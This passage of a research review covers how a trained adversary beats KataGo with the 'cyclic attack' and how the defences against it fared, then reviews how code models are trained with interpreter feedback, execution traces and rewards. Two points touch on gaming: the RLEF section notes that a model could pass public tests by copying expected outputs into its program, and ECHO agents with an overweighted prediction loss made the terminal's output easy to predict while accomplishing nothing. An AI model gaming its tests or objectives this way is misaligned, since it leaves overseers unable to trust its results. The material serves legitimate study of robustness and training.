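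Cautious play probably helps in the games Leela learned from, since the complete network is much stronger than one that stops a layer early. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the training procedure's search on the unsolved puzzles, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move. Training would therefore have corrected the network on these positions if they had come up, but they most likely never did. Leela's network seems to have developed a rule similar to "bring your king to safety" from its training games and to apply it too widely. This complicates Schut and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaZero may play more flexibly than people because it never learned such rules of thumb.

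### A losing strategy that beats KataGo

The most serious failures have been in Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it and dead if its owner can no longer save it. Judging which groups are alive is one of the game's most basic skills.

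KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position while planning its moves. It first won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked this, they trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned what is now called the cyclic attack.

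An expert on the team annotated one game in which the adversary played white and KataGo played black with 1,600 visits of search per move.

- By move 9, White has made several poor moves, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at more than 90%.
- At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. White plays its other stones mostly near the edges, so Black gains control of the centre.
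- From move 74, White slowly surrounds the black stones that surround its small group. Over more than 100 moves, these black stones join up into a ring, with White's small group inside and other white stones outside.
- Until move 189, Black could save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Someone who had played for a few months might find it. Black plays elsewhere, and White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable.
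- The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance of recovering.

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often didn't drop until one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not solve the problem.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
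| No search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits per move already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. With a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

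The adversary plays Go poorly. It loses to amateurs, and it ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness that other programs share. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

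People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

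### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix this weakness by starting a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Within months, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a version with this added training that used 4,096 visits per move.

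Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. One was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network combines information mainly from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore judge groups by a local procedure that fails on large ones. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

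All three remained vulnerable to new versions of the cyclic attack.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the arms race, KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it searched at least a little. A newly trained adversary beat KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

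Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness. One adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo apparently expected to capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade that capture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. No later published defence appears to withstand newly trained adversaries.

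### What KataGo learned about living groups

One interpretation of these losses is that KataGo never had the concept of a living group. To test how it judges rings, Wang and colleagues broke a ring in a position from a real game by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best next move or which groups were alive, but KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. The difference appeared mainly in a few parts of one layer, and training on cyclic attacks altered the same parts. A similar small change had no such effect when the ring was already broken. KataGo's judgement therefore depends partly on whether the stones form a ring, although in this position the ring did not affect whether they would survive.

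The other interpretation is that KataGo has a concept of living groups that works only in the kinds of positions that arise in self-play. It could hardly beat professionals if it often misjudged which groups were alive. During training, it learned to predict which player would own each point on the board, which requires knowing which stones will survive. Its search can also correct the network. In ten games that KataGo lost to an earlier cyclic adversary, it missed its last winning move when searching with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of those games.

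The results of the defences favour the second interpretation, which correctly predicts where KataGo fails. KataGo learned to resist one version of the attack and lost to the next, in which the ring was longer or the group inside it smaller. Tseng and colleagues report that such differences hardly matter to a human defender. If KataGo had a general concept and had just never seen a ring, examples of some rings should have prepared it for others. It seems to have learned a rule, or a collection of rules, that agrees with the real distinction between living and dead groups in almost every position that self-play produces. This is narrower than the concept that a person applies to groups of any shape.

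A pass/fail reward leaves a similar doubt about what a model's states refer to. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training kept KataGo's state because it helped win games. In those games, groups of stones that were alive almost always satisfied KataGo's rule, and vice versa, so it is unclear which property the state represents.

Self-play may help to preserve such errors. A copy of KataGo is unlikely to punish KataGo for leaving a ring undefended, because it also misjudges the ring as safe. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration, and they suggest training against a more varied population of opponents. The vision transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the explanation, but that program also learned by self-play. A strong program trained in some other way would be a better test of whether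 self-play is the cause.

People have blind spots too. The four grandmasters at first missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues suspect this was partly because principles that usually work led them away from the right idea. In their written comments on the later puzzles, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, which is somewhat like what happens in Leela's last layers. The Go experiments were harsher than anything a human player faces. The adversary could practise without limit against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and could consult that opponent's network while choosing its moves. Nobody knows how a grandmaster would do under those conditions.

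KataGo's mistakes are still more serious than the grandmasters'. The grandmasters missed subtle moves in positions that Schut and colleagues had selected for their complexity, and choosing another move did not necessarily lose the game. KataGo lost winning positions because it missed a threat that weak players can see. Even a novice can learn the general defense against the cyclic attack from a short explanation. KataGo can improve only through further training, which so far has taught it about only particular kinds of ring.

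## Training code models by running their code

KataGo learned to win without forming a fully general concept of a living group. A code model could similarly write programs that pass their tests without being able to work out what a program does when it runs. Researchers can measure this gap directly in code, because an interpreter can check both the programs a model writes and its predictions of what programs will do.

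Developers can use an interpreter to reward a model for writing programs that pass their tests, or to record how programs run and train the model to predict those records. The usual measure of prediction is CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python programs on which Code World Model scored 85%.

### Repairing programs from test results

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to use feedback from failed tests to revise their programs. The model reads a programming contest problem and writes a program, which the training software runs on a few public tests. If a test fails, the software adds the results and any error messages to the conversation, and the model tries again, for up to three attempts in total. The software then runs the final program on a larger set of private tests. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and −1 if it fails any,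 and each reply without valid code lowers the reward by 0.2. The private tests are necessary because the feedback reveals the expected outputs of the public ones, so a model could pass those by copying the answers into its program.

In the doubling example, a model whose program counted rounds from 1 would get a message that the program returned 13 instead of 20. It could then look for the part of its code that would produce 13. This message is much more informative than a 0 alone, but the training does not require the model to predict it.

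The table gives the share of 165 test problems that each model solved with three attempts. In some runs the attempts were independent, and in others the model received feedback after each failure.

| Training | 8B, independent | 8B, feedback | 70B, independent | 70B, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 10.5% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| Reward for single attempts | 9.9% | 10.9% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
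| RLEF | 9.5% | 16.0% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before RLEF, feedback barely helped either model, and both often resubmitted the same program. After RLEF, the smaller model did much better with feedback and slightly worse without it, so its whole gain came from using feedback to repair its programs. The larger model improved both with and without feedback.

To test whether the models used the feedback, the researchers replaced it with the results of running a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors. But the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed fell only slightly, so part of the improvement probably came from trying more varied programs.

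Imitation did not teach the models the same skill. The researchers collected conversations in which the untrained 70B model had reached a correct program, and fine-tuned both models to reproduce them. The 8B model then scored 10.0% on the test problems and the 70B model 27.2%, no better than before. This suggests that training with rewards works better than imitating successful conversations, although the conversations came from a model that was itself poor at repair.

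RLEF shows that reward can teach a model to use an interpreter. It gives much less evidence about whether the model could find errors without one, because the interpreter has already run the program by the time the model has to explain the failure.

### Rewarding predictions as well as passes

Rewarding a model only for whether its code passes tests does not reliably make it better at predicting what code will output. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, this training made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model slightly better at predicting outputs and Llama 3.1 8B much worse. Their method, CodeRL+, adds a second reward for predicting what the model's own faulty programs do.

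When the model writes a program that runs but gives the wrong output, the training software keeps the program and its input. Later it shows both to the model and asks for the final value of each variable. The reward is the share of values the model gets right. If the faulty doubling program counts rounds from 1 to 3, the right answer is x = 13 and i = 3. A model that answered i = 3 but x = 20, the value the program should have produced, would score one half.

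The table compares this method with pass/fail reward alone. The writing score is the average over three sets of programming problems.

| Model | Writing, before | Writing, pass/fail | Writing, both rewards | Predicting, before | Predicting, pass/fail | Predicting, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% | 60.8% | 66.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 8B | 30.9% | 30.9% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 26.9% | 40.9% |
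| Qwen 1.5B | 33.5% | 33.5% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 28.0% | 34.9% |

All three models wrote better code with both rewards, even though the prediction task took up about 40% of the prompts and both versions trained for the same number of steps. But the gains in writing were not proportional to the gains in prediction. The second reward raised the 7B model's prediction score by 19 points and its writing score by less than 3. Llama gained 11 points in writing, while its prediction score only returned to its starting level.

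One explanation is that the second reward mainly kept training from making the model worse. With two other training algorithms, pass/fail reward alone lowered the 7B model's code-writing score from 57.8% to 54.3% and 56.2%. Adding the second reward brought these scores to 61.7% and 63.3%. Jiang and colleagues did not tune the settings because each run took about three days. Better-tuned pass/fail training might have narrowed the difference.

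The 85% prediction score should also be read with care, because the extra training task closely resembles the test. In both, the model gets code and an input and has to work out values that the code produces. The score shows that the model learned to follow new programs, but not that it gained this ability by learning to write them. In a test less similar to the training task, the model gets only a problem description and an input, and has to predict what a correct program would output. The 7B model scored 48.8% on this test before training, 48.4% after pass/fail training and 53.2% after training with both rewards.

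Training a model only to predict programs' inputs and outputs did not improve its code writing either. Other researchers trained CodeReasoner this way from the same 7B model. In the same comparison, it scored 78.5% on prediction and 57.7% on writing code, and the writing score was almost the same as the original model's.

Jiang and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the values of variables inside the 7B model. At every layer, the probes read these values more accurately from the version with both rewards than from the other two, most clearly in the middle layers. But the researchers probed each version on programs it had written, so differences in the programs may account for some of the gap. They also split each problem's test cases between training and testing the probes, so the probes could learn what values a problem usually produces. The experiment had no control with scrambled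 labels and no intervention, so it does not show that the model uses these values when it writes code.

### Training on execution traces

A model can also learn to predict execution through ordinary next-token training on text from an interpreter. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *WHAT I CANNOT EXECUTE, I DO NOT UNDERSTAND*, call this Execution Tuning. They took about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs automatically, and recorded more than 1.5 million runs. Llama 3.1 8B could give the complete program state after the next line in 10.6% of cases before this training and 96.3% after it.

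Even at that rate, a model whose errors were independent would get eight lines in a row right only 74% of the time. This version, which kept only the current state in its context and updated it after every line, scored 73.3% on CruxEval. Another version kept all the earlier steps in its context and wrote down only the variables that changed, which raised the score to 79.7%.

Keeping only the current state worked better on long runs than keeping the full history. The researchers tested both versions on nine inputs to a program that simulates a binary counter. The version that updated a single state gave the right answer for eight of them, including a run of 14,055 steps, while the version with the full history was right for five.

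Meta's Code World Model applied the idea on a larger scale. Its traces alternate between the values of the variables and the line that runs next, so the model has to predict both. Besides the 120 million functions, *CWM* describes traces from contest solutions and from the unit tests of more than 21,000 software projects. To measure the effect of the traces, the developers trained 8-billion-parameter models with and without them.

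In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn execution traces into explanations in ordinary English. They discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output and fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on about 80 million of the rest.

All three studies measured prediction on CruxEval and also tested the models on writing code. SWE-bench Verified, in the second row, consists of 500 real problems in existing software. The code-writing scores in the first row come from a separate experiment, in which traces made up a tenth of the training data.

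| Study and model | Prediction without traces | Prediction with traces | Writing test | Writing without traces | Writing with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, Llama 8B | 49.3% | 79.7% | HumanEval | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| *CWM*, 8B | 44.6% | 73.9% | SWE-bench Verified | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Maimon and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 48.5% | 75.5% | HumanEval+ | 65.2% | 65.9% |

Traces raised prediction scores by 27 to 30 points but barely changed writing scores. The 1.8-point writing gain in the first row is doubtful because another trace format lowered the same score to 53.7%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues themselves found no conclusive improvement in writing.

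To write the doubling program, a model has to find a method that fits a description. Tracing the program only requires it to apply each line in turn and keep track of the results, because someone else has already chosen the method. Many faulty programs carry out the wrong method correctly, and tracing code more accurately does not give a model a better one.

Tracing could still reveal that a plan is wrong, but only if the model does it. Code World Model got 87.7% of CruxEval right when it wrote out a full trace, but only 58.1% when it had to predict the return value directly. A model that writes code without tracing it may therefore be unable to use much of what it learned from traces.

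Writing out the steps in ordinary language worked best, at 94.3%. This result partly conflicts with the finding that pass/fail reward does little to improve prediction. Before reward training, Code World Model scored 83.3% by reasoning in words and 87.3% with full traces. Its developers then trained it by reward on contest problems, mathematics and software repairs, none of which involved predicting a given program's output. The score with traces barely changed, while the score with reasoning rose by 11 points. The developers used different sampling settings for the two versions, but the gain is large enough to suggest that a model which learns to reason at length about problems can use the same kind of reasoning to predict what a program will output.

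### Simulating a program before submitting it

Maimon and colleagues tried to use better prediction to improve a model's programs by having it simulate its own code. They first rewarded Code World Model for predicting the outputs of contest programs, which raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 89.6% on one set and from 38.4% to 89.2% on another. Rewards for writing code have had a far smaller effect on prediction. They then trained a version to both solve problems and predict outputs. It was somewhat worse at prediction than a prediction specialist, scoring 80.2% instead of 85.0% on one of the sets, but it could check its own programs by simulating them.

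In one procedure, the model writes several programs, predicts what each will output on the example tests in the problem statement, and submits the one it expects to pass the most tests. In another, it works on a single program. It predicts the program's output on each example, compares this with the expected output, and submits or rewrites the program. This second procedure is the same loop as RLEF, except that the model predicts the outputs instead of getting them from an interpreter.

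| Method | Problems solved, first set | Problems solved, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training, one attempt | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Repair from simulated results | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Repair from real results | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Simulation gave about half the benefit of a real interpreter, but the benefit was small. On the first set, revision turned a failing program into a correct one in 10.4% of cases and broke a correct one in 5.0%. Choosing among several programs helped more, probably because repeated repairs tend to stay close to the first idea.

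The procedure requires a model that predicts well. When Maimon and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same instructions without additional training, its success rate fell by 10.6 points on the first set and 20.1 on the second. The model often mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback.

Models evidently don't do much of this checking on their own. On the first set, the programs Qwen3-32B submitted passed all the example tests only 56.3% of the time, even though the problem statement included those tests. For 79.0% of the problems, at least one of ten attempts passed them. The model could write passing programs for these problems, but it often did not detect that the one it was submitting would fail.

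### Learning from a terminal's output

A coding agent that works in a terminal gives the computer text commands and reads what comes back, such as a list of files or an error message. In ordinary reward training, this output influences the agent's next command, but the agent does not learn to predict it. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents to do both. The quantity that training minimises becomes

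total loss = reward loss + 0.05 × prediction loss

The prediction loss is the usual next-token loss, applied to the terminal's output. It requires no additional attempts, because each session already includes that output. When all 16 attempts at a task fail, the agent learns nothing from the rewards, but it can still learn what its commands did. This mattered because the 8-billion-parameter agent often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its attempts.

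TerminalBench-2.0 is a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks. The researchers ran each agent five times on every task, for 445 attempts per agent. One of the starting models had already trained on about 15,000 demonstrations from a stronger agent.

| Starting model | Successes before | Reward only | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 (1.57%) | 12 (2.70%) | 23 (5.17%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 (4.27%) | 23 (5.17%) | 48 (10.79%) |
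| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 25 (5.62%) | 34 (7.64%) | 35 (7.87%) |

Learning to predict the output roughly doubled the success rate of the first two models, though the counts are small. On 100 easier tasks similar to those in training, all three models scored about 5 to 10 points higher than with reward alone.

The researchers tested whether the agents had learned how terminals behave by measuring how well they predicted terminal output in sessions recorded from a larger model. On tasks like those in training, the 14B agent's average loss per token of output fell from 0.24 to 0.07, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from 79% to 93%. On less familiar tasks, the loss fell from 0.39 to 0.31 and the probability rose from 68% to 73%. Training on reward alone barely changed these figures, though it raised the same model's success on the 100 easier tasks from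 35.3% to 60.3%. An agent can therefore become much better at its tasks while barely improving at predicting its environment.

ECHO improved both abilities, whereas training on traces had improved only prediction. One likely reason is that an agent's success depends directly on the output it learns to predict. An agent that expects a command to reveal why a test failed has a reason to choose that command. ECHO's agents also train on the results of their own commands, so they learn about situations they encounter. Jiang and colleagues found a similar advantage in CodeRL+, where questions about the model's own recent failures worked better than questions prepared before training. The questions about failures were also harder than questions about programs that passed, which may explain part of their value.

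Code World Model's developers got a similar result when they added 3 million recorded sessions of an agent fixing software, including failed ones, to the training data of their 8B model. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 18.4% to 22.1%, while its CruxEval score barely changed. But the model learned to reproduce the agent's commands as well as the computer's responses, so the gain may have come from imitating the agent.

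A model may also learn some of what ECHO teaches from demonstrations. On the 100 easier tasks, Qwen3-8B with ECHO reached 63.7%, almost the same as the model with demonstrations trained by reward alone (63.5%). Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that both methods teach how a session normally unfolds, such as what an error looks like and which file to inspect next. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO made up only half of the difference, and it added almost nothing to a model that already had the demonstrations. The harder tasks may depend more on strategy, which a model can't learn directly from the terminal's output.

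The researchers also switched off the reward and continued training the best 8B agent only on the terminal's output. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 points on another unfamiliar set, but fell by 3.9 points on a third. These are the best results from each run, and for the unfamiliar tasks the researchers first removed sessions with malformed commands. The scripting tasks produce error messages and printed values that often show what to fix next, while the third set depends more on settings and files that the output does not show.

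Prediction cannot fully replace the goal as a training objective. When the researchers gave the prediction loss four times its normal weight, some agents ended up acting in ways that made the terminal's output easy to predict but accomplished nothing.

### Where trace prediction fails

Code World Model often executes individual steps correctly but loses its place in the program. Rahmani tested this with programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. The trace shows every value after every step, so the model never needs to look back past the latest state. Its accuracy still collapsed on programs longer than 64 steps. The model usually failed by writing down a line that did not come next in the program and then applying that line correctly. When Rahmani supplied the right line at each step, the model got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps.

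The model has to predict its place in the program anew each time, unlike a real interpreter, which keeps an exact record of it. The model was mostly right about what an assignment does, but this was not enough to run a program reliably.

Strings cause a different problem. They made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Accuracy on nested string functions fell from 75% for two functions to 58% for three, 39% for four and 25% for five. Rahmani gives an example of how tokens cause such errors, in which a program has to split the text "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs. The separator is a single token on its own, but inside the longer text its characters belong to other tokens, so the model cannot find it by matching tokens. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found that most of their models' errors involved picking characters out of a string or simple string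 operations. More traces would give a model more practice with these cases, but the model would still receive the text as tokens.

Code World Model's CruxEval score rose from 85.0% to 90.4% when the programs were rewritten so that the trace showed more intermediate values. But this makes traces longer, and some are already too long. On programs from HumanEval, the model reached its 8,000-token limit in 4.1% of cases and gave a wrong answer in 4.5%.

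Skipping steps would shorten the traces. *CWM* proposes a "neural debugger", a model that a programmer could use like an ordinary debugger but without running the code. It could jump to a later line, or work backwards to an input that would produce a chosen state. This would help with code that is incomplete or slow to run. Four of Code World Model's developers have since pursued the idea in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*.

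Execution Tuning gives an early indication that skipping lines can reduce accuracy. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a version of their model that could predict the program's state up to ten lines ahead and took the jump with the highest confidence. It needed about 3 steps per function instead of 8, but its score on CruxEval fell from 73.3% to 60.8%.

Working backwards from a program's output to an input is also a partly separate skill. Fine-tuning a model to predict outputs lowered its accuracy at finding an input that would produce a given output, from 42.9% to 41.1%, and training on inputs slightly lowered its accuracy on outputs. In the larger experiment with Code World Model's data, traces raised accuracy at finding inputs from 45.8% to 51.5%, much less than the 29-point gain for outputs.

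A trace of one run can show that a program stopped on a particular input, but no finite trace can show that a program will run forever, or that it stops on every input. Code World Model's developers tested whether the model could tell if a program always stops, using 230 Python programs, half of which do. Answering directly, the model was right 37% of the time, below the 50% it would have scored by always answering that the program stops. With long reasoning it reached 94%, the same as Qwen3-32B, a general model of equal size that had not trained on Meta's traces.

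## Whether reward teaches a domain or draws out what text taught

The code models that improved with feedback from an interpreter had all been trained on vast amounts of text before they received any reward. They may have learned something new about programs from the feedback, or they may have become more reliable at using what they had already learned from text. Most research on this question uses mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Chess is a useful comparison because a program can check the moves, but language models have been trained on much less text about the game.

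### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a set of problems is the average over the set. Researchers usually draw more than k samples per problem and calculate how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one.

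Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training by reward, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 19% | 49.5% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice when only one attempt is allowed. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts because the trained model never solves the second problem, however many times it tries. Curves that cross like this suggest that training concentrated the model's attempts on some solutions it could already find and made it lose others. But an average can hide new abilities, since a model that learned to solve one problem and lost the ability to solve two others would produce the same pattern. Researchers therefore also need to compare which problems each model solves.

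### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given more attempts, in mathematics usually within tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

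The base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could, and the results for code were similar. The trained model therefore had few new abilities that the averages failed to show. Yue and colleagues also made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model's answers. This helped slightly but did not close the gap.

Imitating a much stronger model did extend what a Qwen model could solve. After training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, it scored well above its base model at every k. So pass@k can detect new ability, which in this case came from text.

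The results for code are less direct than those for mathematics. The models in the programming experiments had already been through other training, and one had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison shows what reward added to that training rather than to next-token training alone. Yue and colleagues also left open whether a model trained by reward for much longer would surpass its base model.

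### Answers that a model can guess

A correct answer after hundreds of attempts may be luck. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. A language model can guess better by ruling out implausible answers.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one attempt contained correct reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model had correct reasoning for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had correct reasoning for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck does not explain most of these successes, but the AIME sample is too small to show how much guessing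 affects the curves on hard problems.

Guessing is a smaller problem for code, as long as the tests check a program on many inputs.

Even sound reasoning in one attempt out of 256 is weak evidence of understanding. It shows that the model can produce the solution, but not that it can tell the solution from the 255 failures. We wouldn't say a student understands loops if they wrote one correctly once in 256 tries. If understanding includes getting things right reliably, reward can improve it without adding any solution the base model couldn't produce.

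### Random rewards

Some models have improved even when the reward had nothing to do with the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the best-known case. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it seemed to gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

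The review lists three competing explanations. One is that training limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value, a token at 90% can rise to 100%, but downward updates stop having an effect at 72%. Random updates in both directions could therefore make likely tokens even more likely. This may have strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason about mathematics in a style that resembles code.

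Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated calculations. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. With correct rewards, Qwen also surpassed its benchmark score for the best of 16 attempts, but Llama did not. Accurate rewards can apparently do more than help a model reliably match the best of a few attempts.

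*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) doubts that contamination is the cause, because the problems in its experiments do not come from the sources that Qwen2.5-Math's developers list, though that list may be incomplete. The review's remaining explanation is that stronger models benefit more, since some models outside the Qwen family have also improved and the effect of the update limits seems too small to account for the gains.

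The prompt can affect the results of training even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that such an instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

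By itself, an improvement under accurate rewards is therefore poor evidence of learning. A convincing experiment also compares accurate rewards with random ones and uses problems that the model cannot have read. It should include several model families, because Jiang and colleagues found that the same reward can help one and harm another.

### Rare solutions and longer training

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides may be right about different stages of training. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on automatically checked answers.) They analyse a simplified model that chooses a single token. Before each choice, the model computes a number called a logit for every option and converts the logits into probabilities. On average, one update changes the logit of option v by

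η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

Here η is the learning rate, π(v) is the current probability of option v, A(v) is its score relative to the group, and the sum runs over all other options u. Because of the factor π(v), a rare option gets only a small update, however good it is.

Suppose a model can start a solution in three ways. The table scores each one as its success rate minus the average success rate and omits the learning rate.

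| Method | Success rate | Probability early on | Push early on | Probability later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | 49% | +0.120 | 99% | −0.005 |
| Faulty | 0% | 50% | −0.128 | about 0% | about 0 |
| Best | 100% | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.005 |

Early on, training reinforces the usual method 16 times as strongly as the best one. Once the faulty method is gone, the usual method scores slightly below average, so training starts to replace it with the best one. Yao and colleagues call these stages exploitation and exploration. Stopping after the first stage would leave a narrower model, while continuing could widen the range of problems it can solve.

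This explains how both results could occur, but not which to expect from a particular run. If the model uses the best method in 1% of its attempts, that method appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. If the first stage makes it much rarer, training may never sample it again. Yao and colleagues propose learning only from attempts that score below average, and report that this gives competitive improvements while keeping most of the base model's variety.

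Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address the problems that a model fails on every attempt, from which GRPO learns nothing. In each of three training rounds, the model tries every training problem 256 times to identify those it can just solve and those just beyond its ability. The researchers pick ten of each kind, train the model on solutions from a stronger teacher, and then use GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

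Across five models, training with the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the curriculum-trained version solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

Reward alone did not achieve this, because the method depends on a few written solutions, and Yue and colleagues had found that a teacher's solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve. The starting scores were also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, but another study, discussed next, measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. Some of the improvement may come from finishing answers or formatting them correctly.

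### A few decisions in each solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that make a trained model better. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. In their main experiment, both models read the same unfinished solution. The base model wrote the next token unless the two models' top choices differed, in which case the trained model's choice was used.

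When the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy rose to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from training. Each substitution also affects everything the base model writes afterwards. These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own.

Part of the gain has little to do with mathematics. The trained model begins its answers with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The rest of the gain is harder to reproduce. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. Most of the changes in a sample of successful solutions were to ordinary words.

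One method of making the base model favour its most likely solutions more strongly improved results on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Reward had changed which step the model preferred at particular points, so a general sharpening of the base model's preferences does not explain most of the benefit.

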